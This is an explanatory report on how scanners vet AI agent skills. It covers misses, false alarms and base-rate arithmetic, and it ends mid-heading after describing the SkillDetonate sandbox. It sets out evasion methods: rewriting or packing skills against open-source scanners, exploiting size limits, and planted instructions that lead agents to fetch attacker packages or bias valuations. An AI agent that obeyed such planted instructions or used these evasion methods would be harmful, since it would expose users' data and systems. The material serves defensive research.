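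The most common reason for a dismissal was that the skill contained no harmful program. This reason appeared 92 times in skill-vetter's results and 90 times in AI-Infra-Guard's. Both scanners had detected harmful instructions, such as running a script from elsewhere, but discounted them because the script wasn't in the skill's folder. This is a serious weakness when the agent or the user can carry out the instructions, as with the fake Yahoo Finance tool on ClawHub.

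AI-Infra-Guard dismissed another 120 findings as outside its remit. In one case, it found that a financial-analysis skill told the agent to bias company valuations, but classed this as a compliance matter. In 29 cases, a finding disappeared between an early stage and the final report without explanation. skill-vetter let 19 skills through on condition that the user first fix the problem. One of these skills would download and run outside code. skill-vetter advised the user to remove that step or check the code, but the skill stayed available with the step still in it.

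LLM judges missed some attacks because the malicious content never reached the model. Cisco's scanner leaves out content above a size limit, and in 39 of its 66 cases this removed the skill's main instructions. Skillspector sometimes missed attacks because its LLM is instructed not to report the kinds that its rules are meant to catch, so when the rules also fail to match, neither part reports anything.

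Detecting more attacks would not alone have prevented most of the misses by LLM-based scanners. A scanner also has to block code based on what it detects, and the simplest way to get it to do so is to make it stricter.

### What stricter settings catch

skillscan-security detected one malicious skill uploading customer data and reported it as undeclared network access, but graded the finding "medium", which is too low to block a skill. Blocking every skill with that type of finding would have stopped 48.3% of the malicious skills, but also 29.3% of the harmless ones.

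Malicious and harmless skills often perform the same operations. Yang and colleagues classified 2,790 findings that had contributed to false alarms. Access to credentials or to files on the user's computer accounted for 36%. For example, a scanner blocked a skill that makes phone calls because it sent a secret key over the internet, but the skill was only logging in to the phone service that had issued the key. Another 19% concerned code that an outsider might be able to exploit, but an outsider could influence the operation in only 1% of those findings.

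Wording also causes false alarms. One harmless skill included an instruction not to ask for permission before moving on to phase 3, the next step of the agent's task, and a scanner flagged this as an attempt to get around the user. Cisco's scanner and skill-vetter also flagged skills because they could not inspect all the contents. This precaution makes sense if the aim is to avoid misses, but missing files are not evidence of an attack.

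A more cautious scanner can raise many more false alarms. When Yang and colleagues switched skill-vetter from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4, its misses fell from 62 to 48, but its false alarms rose from 37 to 182, or about ten more for each miss avoided.

Scanners can improve a good deal without becoming stricter, because better judgement can reduce both misses and false alarms. The same team added instructions to skill-vetter that addressed the mistakes they had found, then tested it on fresh skills. With GPT-5.4, on 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills from *MalSkillBench*, average misses fell from 10.7 to 6.3 and average false alarms from 66.3 to 8.7. The gains depend on the model and the samples. F1 improved in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but not for Qwen3.6 on SkillSafetyBench, where misses rose from about 109 to 114.

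### Why most alarms are false

In Yang and colleagues' test, 60% of the skills were malicious. On a real marketplace nearly all skills are harmless, so a stricter scanner would raise many more false alarms for each malicious skill it caught.

A survey by Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, a base rate of 0.16%. At that rate, a marketplace of 100,000 skills would contain about 160 malicious ones. If the Sentry scanner from *MalSkillBench* checked them all with the same error rates, it would catch 98.4% of the malicious skills, or about 157, and miss 3. It would also flag 23.4% of the 99,840 harmless skills, producing about 23,400 false alarms. Of the roughly 23,550 total alarms, about 0.7% would be real.

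This is the base-rate problem. A scanner can catch nearly all malware and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because there is so much more harmless code for it to be wrong about. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table repeats the calculation for two higher base rates. The 1.9% is the share that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed as malicious in their collection, and the 5.2% is an assumption for comparison.

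| Base rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 157 | 3 | 23,400 | 0.7% |
| 1.9% | 1,870 | 30 | 23,000 | 7.5% |
| 5.2% | 5,117 | 83 | 22,200 | 19% |

Even at 5.2%, about four in five alarms are false. The number of false alarms barely changes between rows because most skills are harmless in all three.

For half the alarms to be real at a base rate of 0.16%, the scanner could flag only about 1 harmless skill in 630. VirusTotal did better than that in *MalSkillBench*, with 4 in 4,000. In the same marketplace it would raise about 100 false alarms and catch 35 malicious skills, so about a quarter of its alarms would be real, but it would miss the other 125. (Four false alarms are too few to fix the rate precisely.)

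At this base rate, switching from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 would catch two or three more malicious skills in the whole marketplace and add about 24,500 false alarms, or more than 9,000 for each extra catch. In the test, the switch added about ten false alarms for each extra catch. The ratio is higher in the marketplace because a much smaller proportion of its skills are malicious, while the error rates are the same.

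The calculation assumes that the test samples resemble the marketplace. The 4,000 harmless skills in *MalSkillBench* are popular ones, and less popular skills may produce more or fewer false alarms. Some of the 4,000 may also be malicious. *MalSkillBench* counted them as harmless because they had passed ClawHub's checks and had many downloads, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate download counts. Even so, mislabelled skills can't explain most of the 937 false alarms. If 1.9% of the 4,000 were malicious, they would account for at most 76.

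### How many skills are malicious?

The two measured base rates differ by a factor of twelve, and neither is obviously wrong.

Some of the difference comes from how many suspects people had time to check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' tools found at least one critical-level issue in 534 of the 3,984 skills (13.4%), but the team reported only the 76 malicious skills (1.9%) that it had confirmed by hand. The 1.9% is therefore a minimum for that collection. The base rate would reach 13.4% if every flagged skill were malicious, which is very unlikely because such findings are often false. Any attacks that the tools missed entirely would also raise it.

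Researchers also disagree about which skills are confirmed as malicious. If only the 95 skills that Yang and colleagues accepted from the larger survey count, the base rate falls to about 0.10%, and the share of the Sentry scanner's alarms that are real falls from 0.7% to 0.4%. Yang and colleagues also reviewed 193 skills labelled malicious in *MalSkillBench*'s public samples and accepted 148. Wang and colleagues excluded 34 skills that some collections had labelled malicious and others harmless, though the copies differed only in formatting. But Yang and colleagues attributed only 65 of the 3,178 misses they examined, about 2%, to wrong labels.

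Duplicates complicate the count further. Yang and colleagues removed them from *MalSkillBench*'s 703 public samples and were left with the 193 skills in that review. Two accounts had uploaded 569 of the 703. The base rate can change considerably depending on whether a skill uploaded 50 times under different names counts once or 50 times. Both choices are reasonable, since a marketplace has to deal with all 50 uploads, while a researcher studying how varied the attacks are learns of only one attack.

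The base rate of malicious skills also depends on where and when they are counted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues included every skill that ClawHub had hosted up to early February 2026, even those since removed. The 100 popular skills that set off none of their three most serious detectors came from a different hub, skills.sh. A single campaign can also change the figures quickly. *MalSkillBench* cites a report by the security firm Antiy that attackers uploaded 1,184 malicious skills to ClawHub in one coordinated operation. A scanner that checks uploads during such a campaign faces a much higher base rate than a user who installs only well-known skills.

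Some larger figures count vulnerable skills rather than malicious ones. Yang and colleagues cite a survey in which 26.1% of 31,132 skills had at least one vulnerability, meaning a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Most people who write vulnerable skills presumably mean no harm, so using 26.1% as the base rate for malware would make scanners' alarms look far more trustworthy than they are.

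### How false alarms turn into misses

Yang and colleagues collected the public audit reports for 84,560 skills on ClawHub. NVIDIA's skillspector advised against installing 45.8% of them (about 38,700) and reported an issue in 91.4%.

Even if those 38,700 included every malicious skill, at most about 4% of the warnings would be right at a base rate of 1.9%, and at most 0.4% at a base rate of 0.16%. A user who obeyed every warning would give up almost half the marketplace, nearly all of it harmless. A user who needs a flagged skill has good reason to ignore the warning, and more reason to ignore the next one if the skill works and nothing bad happens.

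When a user ignores a correct warning, the result is the same as a miss. Suppose a scanner misses 1.6% of malicious skills, and users ignore half its warnings without being able to tell which are right. They then install half of the 98.4% it caught, so the effective miss rate is 1.6% + 49.2%, or 50.8%. If a less strict scanner misses 7.0% but users ignore only a tenth of its warnings, its effective miss rate is 16.3%. The proportions of ignored warnings are invented to illustrate how a scanner with fewer misses in the laboratory can protect people less well.

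A marketplace could block every flagged skill until a person has reviewed it, rather than leave the decision to users. Daily submissions to major platforms have risen to more than 500, according to a figure cited in *MalSkillBench*. With 500 submissions a day, 0.16% of them malicious, the Sentry scanner would flag about 117 harmless skills daily, while fewer than one malicious skill would arrive on average. If each review took ten minutes, reviewing one day's false alarms would take almost 20 hours. The reviewers would also have to stay alert through thousands of harmless skills, and any malicious skill they approved by mistake would be another miss.

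The operator can instead loosen the threshold or add a stage that discards doubtful findings, as skillspector does with its second LLM pass. With Qwen3.6, the LLM mode flagged 7.0% of harmless skills, compared with 17.3% for the rules alone. But in 109 cases across the three models, the LLM mode let through a malicious skill that the rules would have blocked. It still missed fewer malicious skills overall, because its other LLM checks found attacks that the rules had not. In 324 of AI-Infra-Guard's 412 misses, its review stage, which also filters out false alarms, had discarded a correct finding.

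ClawHub's own engine is an extreme case because it blocks only skills that its rules classify as outright malicious. In the test, it blocked none of the 591 harmless skills but let through 820 of the 886 malicious ones. An operator might still prefer it to a scanner that flags a quarter of the catalogue, because users can take its few alarms seriously.

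## What happens when attackers can test their code against the scanner?

*MalSkillBench* and the other benchmarks gave each malicious skill one chance to get past a scanner. A real attacker who fails can change the skill and try again, and needs only one version to pass.

A 5% miss rate on a fixed collection means that 5 in 100 skills passed the scanner unchanged. It doesn't measure how many changes the other 95 would have needed to pass. That number could be very different for two scanners with the same miss rate if one looks for particular words and the other looks for something the attack can't work without.

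### Submit, read, change, resubmit

The attacker submits a program, reads the verdict, changes whatever seems to have caused it, and submits the program again. This continues until the scanner passes a version that still does the intended harm, which is the only version victims receive.

Makers of ordinary malware already do this with counter-antivirus services, which check whether antivirus products would detect a file. Criminals disguised their malware, tested it on AVCheck or a similar service, and deployed it only once nothing detected it, according to *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated* by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The Record reported that Dutch police called AVCheck one of the largest such services in the world. The market for these services shows that some attackers routinely adapt to scanners, but not what share of malware is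 tested and revised this way.

An attacker who writes agent skills may be able to test them without paying anyone. Cisco's skill-scanner and several competing scanners are open source, so the attacker can run them privately as often as they like, and defenders never see the versions that get caught.

### What sixty tries are worth

Suppose each new version has the same chance *p* of passing, whatever happened to the earlier ones. The chance that all of *n* versions fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so

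chance that at least one passes = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 5%, the scanner stops 19 versions out of 20 on average, but the chance that at least one of 60 versions gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%.

| Chance that one version passes | After 10 tries | After 60 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 299 |
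| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Making the scanner fifty times better makes the attacker's search about fifty times longer. That would discourage someone who edits by hand, but not necessarily someone who automates the work. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cisco's scanner took about 21 seconds per skill in a test. At that speed, one computer would run 2,995 scans in about 17.5 hours.

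Real versions are not independent, because they share most of their code and have the same purpose. The 5% could be an average over two equally common kinds of malware, one whose versions pass 10% of the time and one whose versions never pass. After 60 tries, nearly every attacker with the first kind would have succeeded and none with the second kind would have, so the overall success rate would be about 50% instead of 95%.

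Detailed feedback makes a scanner easier to evade. Suppose a scanner detects ten problems in a skill, and each fix the attacker tries has a 50% chance of working. If the scanner returns only "safe" or "malicious", the attacker has to fix all ten problems in the same attempt, which takes 1,024 tries on average. If it lists the problems, the attacker can fix them one at a time, at an average of two tries each, and needs about 20. A numerical score also helps the attacker, because it shows whether a change brought the skill closer to a "safe" verdict.

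The attacker's search slows down when the verdict depends on a robust feature, one the attacker can't easily change without breaking the attack. For example, a skill that steals a file has to read the file and send it somewhere. But a scanner that only reads the skill has to recognise those actions from a description, which can be written in many ways. Even perfect recognition wouldn't be enough to decide the verdict, because harmless skills also read and send files.

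### Skills revised against known rules

In July 2026, Ji and colleagues automated the loop for agent skills. They started with 1,613 malicious skills from ClawHub and assumed that the attacker could read each scanner's rules and prompts, which is realistic for open-source tools. They surveyed nine scanners and reported results for eight.

Their program made two kinds of change. The first rewrote or rearranged whatever had triggered a finding. After each edit, the program reran the scanner and kept the edit only if the scanner reported fewer findings and the essential parts of the attack were still in place. Otherwise it undid the edit and tried something else. The second kind packed the original skill where the scanner didn't look, behind a harmless-looking cover, for the agent to restore later.

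Packing got more than 90% of the skills past every scanner, and at least 96% past each of the six that ran without a language model. Rewriting got more than 80% past five of those six, and 96% past Cisco's scanner. Rewriting did worst against one called Vigile, where 67.7% passed. Against Nova, which compares meanings as well as exact wording, rewriting removed fewer than half of the findings.

Disguise alone did not explain these results. Ji and colleagues also tried VulMask, an earlier disguising method, and it did not reduce the number of findings on any of the eight scanners. In a separate test on 150 malicious skills, Cisco's scanner caught 64.0% of the originals, 84.7% of the VulMask versions and 5.3% of the versions rewritten to evade it. VulMask differs from the rewriting method in more than one way, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of testing against the scanner.

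The 1,613 skills came from published lists of known malicious publishers, names and files, so existing detectors already flagged all of them. Each scanner's percentage also covers only the skills that scanner had flagged before any changes. This is a sensible way to measure evasion, but it doesn't give the miss rate for malicious skills in general. The percentages are less certain for the two scanners that used an LLM, Cisco's and Nova, which were tested on a random sample of only 100 skills because of the cost. Even if Nova had flagged all 100 before the changes, a pass rate of 90% would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 83% to 95%.

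A disguised skill is useful to an attacker only if it still works. Ji and colleagues applied both kinds of change to the skills in a set of ordinary agent tasks, and neither OpenAI's Codex nor Anthropic's Claude Code did detectably worse with the altered skills. Most of the disguised attacks must also have kept working, because the team's sandbox detector, which judges skills by what they do when run, still caught 84% of rewritten and 91% of packed skills in a set of 622 real malicious ones.

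### How long does it take a person?

In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes a much smaller test done by hand. It wrote four malicious skills and got past every scanner it tried: the two checks on ClawHub, Cisco's scanner, and the three outside services that skills.sh uses.

The team devised and built three of the four skills in under an hour, using standard tricks and a quick look at the scanners' source code. One of the three exploited a limit on how much text a scanner reads. The other two put the harmful part in file types that scanners handle badly.

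The fourth skill openly told the agent to fetch software packages from a source the attacker controlled, and presented this as routine company policy. Creating it took a few hours because the team had to find wording that the LLM judges would accept. Cisco's scanner, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, listed the new package source as a finding but graded it "low" and rated the skill safe.

Trail of Bits blames the scanners for being static, which gives an attacker "unlimited bites at the apple". The company also proposed improvements to Cisco's scanner, including a strict mode that rejects files it can't inspect. That mode would stop one of the file tricks but not the fourth skill, which contains only permitted files.

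Four skills written by professionals can't establish a pass rate, and Trail of Bits did not try every skill on every scanner. But the test suggests that evasion takes a few hours of skilled work, which is worth little compared with what an attacker might steal from even one well-connected agent.

The security vendor Adversa AI tested eight open-source scanners, mostly with their optional LLM stages switched off, and got a malicious skill past all eight. For nearly every attack, it scanned a plain version as well as the disguised one. In 27 of the combinations of scanner and attack that looked like successful evasions, the scanner had missed the plain version too, which means it had no working defence against that attack, disguised or not.

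Results also depended heavily on which attack was used against which scanner. Rewording a harmful instruction or translating it into Spanish defeated all five scanners that had caught the original. But NVIDIA's skillspector caught every encoded command in the main test, while three other scanners caught none of them. Adversa AI had first tried to predict the outcomes by reading the scanners' source code, but 53 of its 77 predictions were wrong, some too optimistic and some too pessimistic. An attacker who only read the code would presumably make similar mistakes, which they could avoid by running the scanner and seeing immediately whether it caught the attack.

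Language-model defences in general have the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

### Do trained classifiers hold up better?

A trained classifier scores a program based on its features, so an attacker has no list of rules to work through. The features are easy to change in theory but harder to change in a working program, since one edit may alter several at once.

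*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes four conditions for such an attack. The attacker can use only certain kinds of edit, and the program must still do what it did before. The result should look plausible to a person, and the changes must survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of unused code.

They then attacked DREBIN, a classifier for Android apps. DREBIN's score is a weighted sum,

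score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*,

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the app has feature *i* and 0 if it doesn't, *w*ᵢ is the weight learned for that feature, and *b* is a constant. A positive score means "malware". Features typical of harmless apps have negative weights, so adding enough of them brings the score below zero. Pierazzi and colleagues wrote a program that took pieces of real harmless apps and inserted them into malicious ones, in a place where they would never run.

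DREBIN caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, a miss rate of about 10%. The program then produced an evasive version of every app that DREBIN had caught, except those on which the editing software crashed. Editing usually took less than 100 seconds. The attacker in this experiment knew everything about the classifier, including its weights.

The team also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that caps the size of each weight. If no feature can lower the score by more than *k*, an app with score *s* needs at least *s*/*k* added features to pass. With a score of 5 and a cap of 0.25, that means at least 20 features. Evasion took more edits, but software made them, and the attack again succeeded for every app. Hardening also made the scanner worse at detecting unmodified malware. Before any attack, Sec-SVM caught only 4,108 of the apps and missed about 31%, three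 times as many as DREBIN.

*PhantomCall* (2026) drops the assumption that the attacker has complete knowledge. Its attacker can only submit a Windows program and read the classifier's score. The attack adds small functions that run but have no effect, changing the program's map of function calls. The best version of the attack succeeded for 85% to 100% of the malware that three quite different classifiers had caught at thresholds that flag 0.1% or 1% of harmless programs.

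*StratDef* (2022) mentions the concern that evasive samples made in research may not work. *PhantomCall* checked this by running 1,706 of its evasive programs in a sandbox, and 86% to 97% still behaved like the originals, depending on the classifier and threshold. Off-the-shelf tools for disguising code evaded the two classifiers they were tried on at most 3.76% of the time.

*PhantomCall* also measured how much feedback helped against two of the classifiers. The attack succeeded for 94% to 100% of samples when it used the score to search for the best content at each place it altered, and for 38% to 74% when it picked the content at random. But the random method produced evasive files 2.7 to 7.6 times as fast, because it spent no time on difficult cases. Feedback therefore matters most to an attacker who needs one particular program to pass. An attacker with thousands of samples who doesn't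 care which get through can manage with much less feedback.

The third classifier used only the functions and the calls between them. When the attack added no new functions, it succeeded against this classifier at most 0.9% of the time. When it did add them, it succeeded 97.4% of the time at the stricter threshold for flagging a file and 85.0% at the looser one. However, it had to add thousands of functions at each altered place, whereas one to three had been enough against the other classifiers.

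A more drastic design is the monotonic classifier, in which an added feature can only raise the score, so padding malware with harmless code can't lower it. But Pierazzi and colleagues report that someone has to spend considerable time choosing features that are hard to change, and that when used on Windows malware, these classifiers raised many false alarms and detected 13% less on average.

### Would it help to hide the scanner or limit the tries?

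Defenders can try to stop attackers from testing code against the scanner they need to evade. Ji and colleagues' results give this idea some support. When the team rewrote the 622 real malicious skills to evade Cisco's scanner, its detection rate fell from 98.6% to 10.1%. The team also asked an ordinary LLM agent, which the rewriting had not been tuned against, whether each skill was malicious. The agent's detection rate fell only from 84.1% to 79.4%. This suggests that attackers may gain very little if they can only practise on a different scanner from the one they face.

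But evasion sometimes carries over to other scanners. Packing, which was less specific to one scanner, reduced the agent's detection to 56.6%. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) notes that malware built to evade one model can also evade another. Trail of Bits got past VirusTotal's LLM-based analysis, even though it is proprietary, with a trick simple enough to try on any scanner.

Keeping a scanner's code secret also doesn't hide its verdicts. ClawHub publishes its audit reports, so an attacker can upload a skill and read what the scanners flagged. A marketplace could publish less, but then an honest developer whose skill it blocked wouldn't know what to fix.

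Limiting submissions reduces the number of tries, the other term in the formula. If each version has a 5% chance of getting through, five tries give the attacker a 23% chance overall, compared with 95% for sixty. But an attacker can still get sixty tries by using twelve accounts, and ClawHub requires only a sufficiently old GitHub account. A limit also does nothing against someone who runs their own copy of the scanner, so it isn't much use unless the scanner is kept secret. None of these studies tested a submission limit. The closest evidence is *PhantomCall*'s comparison, in which removing much of the feedback reduced the attacker's success substantially but didn't eliminate it. A marketplace that can see the failed attempts can also treat a run of nearly identical rejected uploads as suspicious.

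Randomising means varying the rules, models or settings from scan to scan, so that the attacker can't tell whether a change helped or they got lucky. Whether this works depends on how the marketplace uses the verdicts. Suppose a malicious skill passes any single scan 30% of the time. If one pass is enough, randomness helps the attacker, who can resubmit the same file until it gets through. If the skill has to pass three independent scans, its chance drops to 2.7%, though sixty resubmissions would raise the chance of getting through at least once to 81%. Requiring three passes would also block more skills from honest developers. A harmless skill that triggers a false alarm in 10% of scans would fail at least one of three scans 27% of the time.

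These figures are invented, and neither Trail of Bits nor Ji and colleagues tested deliberate randomising. The results of LLM judges such as AI-Infra-Guard already vary by accident from scan to scan, but this variation doesn't guarantee safety. Trail of Bits reports that its fourth skill was "reliably" marked safe by Cisco's scanner.

### Training on evasive samples

Defenders can also run the loop themselves and train the classifier on what gets through. *PhantomCall* tried this at the threshold that flags 1% of harmless programs:

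| What the classifier examines | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Raw bytes | 99.9% | 81.0% |
| Code structure and function calls | 97.1% | 82.7% |
| Functions and the calls between them | 85.0% | 26.3% |

For the first two classifiers, the attacker also had to make two to three times as many changes and took 2.7 to 4.4 times as long to produce evasive files. These are real gains, particularly for the third classifier, but they were measured against one attack, and training against it may not help against a different kind of edit. According to *StratDef*, earlier defences of this kind, most of them developed for image recognition, have had mixed success.

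Defenders can also look for traces of the disguise. One simple rule in *PhantomCall* flagged every altered file but also 9.5% of harmless programs. A narrower rule caught 99.9% of the altered files and flagged only 0.1% of harmless ones. But once the attack linked its added functions to one another, the narrower rule caught only 10.5% of the altered files. The rule still helped, because evading it weakened the attack. Against the third classifier, at the looser threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 50.7%.

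Scanners can also be too suspicious of disguised code. In a test by *SkillSentry* (2026), some scanners no longer recognised harmful skills after the code was rewritten. NVIDIA's skillspector still flagged all of them, but also flagged 80% to 93% of the harmless skills.

### Closing the testing services

Police have targeted services that let attackers test their malware against scanners. On 27 May 2025, authorities seized four domains and a server connected with AVCheck and put up a fake login page to warn its users, SecurityWeek reported. They also took the service's database. The U.S. Department of Justice said the operation disrupted a syndicate that helped criminals keep their malware from being detected, and it linked the services to known ransomware groups.

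The seizure deprived some criminals of a convenient tool, and the database might help investigators find customers. The seizure's lasting effect on how much malware goes undetected is unclear, because customers could have moved to another service or bought the antivirus products and tested against them privately, which is more work but doesn't require a syndicate's help. The operation probably changed very little for people who write malicious skills, since they can download many of the scanners for free.

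## How is malicious code hidden, and does watching it run expose it?

An attacker who revises a skill to get it past a scanner usually obfuscates it, which means changing how the code looks but not what it does. Software companies also obfuscate their products to make them harder to copy, so obfuscation isn't proof of malice. Other malicious code does nothing harmful until the right moment, so even a tool that runs it may miss the threat.

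### Four ways to hide harm

Packing compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine that restores it at run time. A static scanner can read the routine, but the rest of the file is meaningless data, without the byte patterns, function names and readable text on which the scanner would normally base a verdict. Bueno, Compton and colleagues explain in *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (2013) that packing works so well against signatures because analysts have to write signatures by hand, while packing software produces new versions automatically. In a packed skill, the hidden material can include plain-language instructions, which the agent unpacks and then follows.

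Some malware changes its code each time it copies itself, for example by encrypting itself under a new key or replacing its instructions with different ones that have the same effect. The copies have different hashes and may share few byte patterns, so a scanner has little evidence that they are related. A tool that compares what instructions do can still recognise many of the variants, as Christodorescu's tool did with the Netsky and Bagle worms.

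Malware can also wait for a date, a command or a particular machine. A static scanner can still read the waiting code, unless the attacker has packed it too, but it may not be able to determine whether the condition will ever hold. This method works best against tools that run the code, because they record only the branches that the program takes.

In a skill, an attacker can also split an attack between instructions and scripts. The text asks the agent to run a script as a routine step, and the script steals data. Each part may look ordinary, so a scanner that examines files one at a time misses the connection between them. *The Devil Wears Markdown* cites a study of skills that leak credentials, in which 76.3% of cases required reading the description and the code together. The skill may also fetch the harmful part from outside after the scan, so the scanned folder doesn't contain it.

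### How hard can attackers make code to read?

Scanners that analyse what code does are harder to fool than scanners that match bytes. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda tested how well an attacker could evade such scanners. They mainly used opaque constants, which are calculations that always produce the same number, but one that is hard to work out by reading the code without running it. An attacker can use these calculations to replace fixed numbers in a program, such as the location of the next instruction to run. A scanner that can't determine these numbers can't trace which parts of the program run or what data they use.

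The strongest version relies on satisfiability, the problem in Spinellis's proof. The program contains a logical formula that no combination of true and false values can satisfy. At run time it picks a combination at random, tests the formula and always gets "false". To be certain of that result without running the program, a scanner has to prove that no combination works, which can take an impractically long time. Running the test is quick by comparison, because on average the program had to check fewer than seven of the formula's clauses before it found one that failed.

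Moser and colleagues obfuscated three worms that four commercial scanners had all recognised. Afterwards, Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all three worms, and McAfee and AntiVir missed one each. McAfee's and AntiVir's remaining detections depended on a few bytes in the worms' data, and changing those bytes defeated them as well. A research tool that looked for a behaviour, a program copying itself to another location, went from detecting all three worms to none. Only 11 of 774 ordinary Linux programs crashed after the team obfuscated them.

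Moser and colleagues described their scheme as provably hard for any static analyser. Sheridan and Sherr, in *On Manufacturing Resilient Opaque Constructs Against Static Analysis* (2016), found that this claim needed more support. A problem can be NP-complete even if only some of its cases are hard, and the obvious ways of generating formulas tend to produce ones a computer can solve quickly. They therefore designed formulas with six clauses for every variable. Proving by resolution (a standard method) that such a formula has no solution requires a proof whose length grows exponentially with the number of variables.

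Each clause in these formulas joins three variables, or their opposites, with "or", so a random choice of values fails any one clause with probability 1/8. With *n* variables,

chance that given values satisfy a random formula = (7/8)<sup>6*n*</sup>.

For 20 variables, this is about one in nine million, so the attacker can rely on the formula coming out false. But an analyst can also assume that every such test comes out false and accept an occasional mistake. Sheridan and Sherr report that targeted rules of thumb defeat even their own formulas with high probability. They conclude that opaque constants and similar tricks deserve considerable scepticism.

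*LOOP* (2015) describes another way to undo this kind of hiding. The tool records a run of the program and uses a logic solver to find conditions that always have the same result. Because it starts from a recording, it withstands most tricks that confuse tools that only read code.

These results show that an attacker can make code require a great deal of computation to read exactly, but a scanner could still flag the code because it is obfuscated. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this would also flag legitimate software that companies obfuscate to protect it.

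Detecting packing is difficult in the same way. Bueno and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether a program ever runs code that was not among its original instructions, or overwrites those instructions. No method can always decide this if programs have unlimited memory. The problem is decidable with limited memory and NP-complete with limited running time. But even a perfect detector would only identify programs that unpack something, which many harmless programs also do.

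### Code that only its target can decrypt

An attacker can encrypt the payload and leave the key out of the file. Riordan and Schneier (1998), in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*, describe programs that build the key from data in their surroundings. They proposed this for "mobile agents", programs that move from one computer to another, so that even someone who analysed an agent would not learn its purpose.

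Suppose the key depends on the internal name of one company's network. The program can then decrypt its payload only on that network, because it computes the wrong key anywhere else. A static scanner has the whole file but can't read the encrypted payload. Running the program in a sandbox won't expose the payload either, unless the sandbox reproduces the detail the key depends on.

The method hides what the payload does but not that the program contains encrypted data, so a strict scanner could still block it. An analyst can also find the key by trying every plausible value of the data it is derived from, which is feasible if there are a million plausible network names. And the attacker has to know something distinctive about the victim in advance. That makes the method practical against one company but awkward for malware meant for everyone, since a key that works on every computer would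 work on the analyst's too.

### Is perfect obfuscation possible?

Some programs cannot be perfectly obfuscated, at least under the strictest definition. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) defines a program as perfectly obfuscated if its code reveals nothing beyond what anyone could learn by trying inputs and observing outputs. The paper constructs programs that no obfuscator can hide this way, however much computing time it has. Anyone who has the code of such a program, in any form, can quickly reconstruct the original source, but someone who can only run it learns practically nothing about the source. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as does most cryptography.

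This theorem helps scanners very little. Its proof uses contrived programs, and a malware author doesn't need a method that hides every program, only one that hides a single program from tools that examine it for a few seconds or minutes. Barak and colleagues also stress that weaker kinds of obfuscation may be possible, and propose two definitions of them.

Cryptographers have since shown how to achieve one of these, indistinguishability obfuscation, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. If two programs of the same size compute the same thing, no efficient method can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. This hides differences in how the programs were written, but it isn't guaranteed to make a harmful program indistinguishable from a harmless one, because the two do different things. Malware writers have little need for it, since much simpler disguises work.

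Even a perfectly obfuscated program would have to do the same things as the original, so anyone could still run it and watch what it does.

### What a disguise can't change

Ji and colleagues argue for dynamic analysis because an attacker can change a skill's appearance almost without limit but can't avoid the actions an attack requires. Theft requires reading a secret and sending it somewhere, and installing other malware requires creating or starting a program. These actions go through the operating system, which can record them however the attacker wrote the code.

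Test runs are still subject to the undecidability results, however. Juan Tapiador's 3OHA post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) gives Cohen's reason, which is that a virus may act only on particular inputs, and finding those inputs requires analysing the code. Dynamic analysis therefore works well against disguised code but much less well against malware that stays inactive until it receives a particular input.

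The recorded effects can also be ambiguous, since harmless programs read and send files too. Some harm involves no suspicious action at all. The financial-analysis skill, for example, contained instructions for the agent to bias its valuations, so a tool that looks for stolen secrets would find nothing.

### How SkillDetonate works

Ji and colleagues call their sandbox detector SkillDetonate. It reaches a verdict in five steps, without asking the agent for an opinion:

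1. SkillDetonate gives the skill to an ordinary coding agent inside a closed environment. It records the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as reading a file, starting another program or using the network.
2. If the skill writes new instructions into its own folder during the run, SkillDetonate passes them to the same agent to follow. This exposes packed skills, whose real instructions don't exist in readable form until the agent has unpacked them.
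3. When anything in the sandbox tries to read a sensitive file, such as a stored password, SkillDetonate returns a unique marker in place of the contents. The skill's own files read normally, and any other file appears not to exist.
4. SkillDetonate traces where the marked data goes.
5. It flags the skill if marked data reaches a network address that isn't on an approved list, if the skill writes outside the folders it is allowed to use, or if it installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

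Tracing the marker is the difficult part, because a skill can compress or encrypt the data and make the marker unrecognisable. SkillDetonate therefore tracks which programs have read marked files and treats every file they write afterwards as marked, whatever it contains. Ordinary tracing tools also can't follow data through a language model. But the agent receives the marker instead of the secret, so if the marker later appears in a command the agent issues, it must have come from the sensitive file.

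Ji and colleagues removed these parts one at a time to test how much each contributed. Without the markers, detection hardly changed, but false alarms rose from 2% to 16% because SkillDetonate could no longer distinguish a skill that stole a secret from one that only accessed a sensitive file or used the network. Removing the second step cut detection of packed skills from 95.3% to 30.0%.

The verdict depends on what the operator has listed as sensitive and which addresses they have approved. The spreadsheet skill that uploads the user's file would break the rule on secrets only if the operator had listed the spreadsheet as sensitive. Theft through an approved address would not break the rule.

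### How well does it do?

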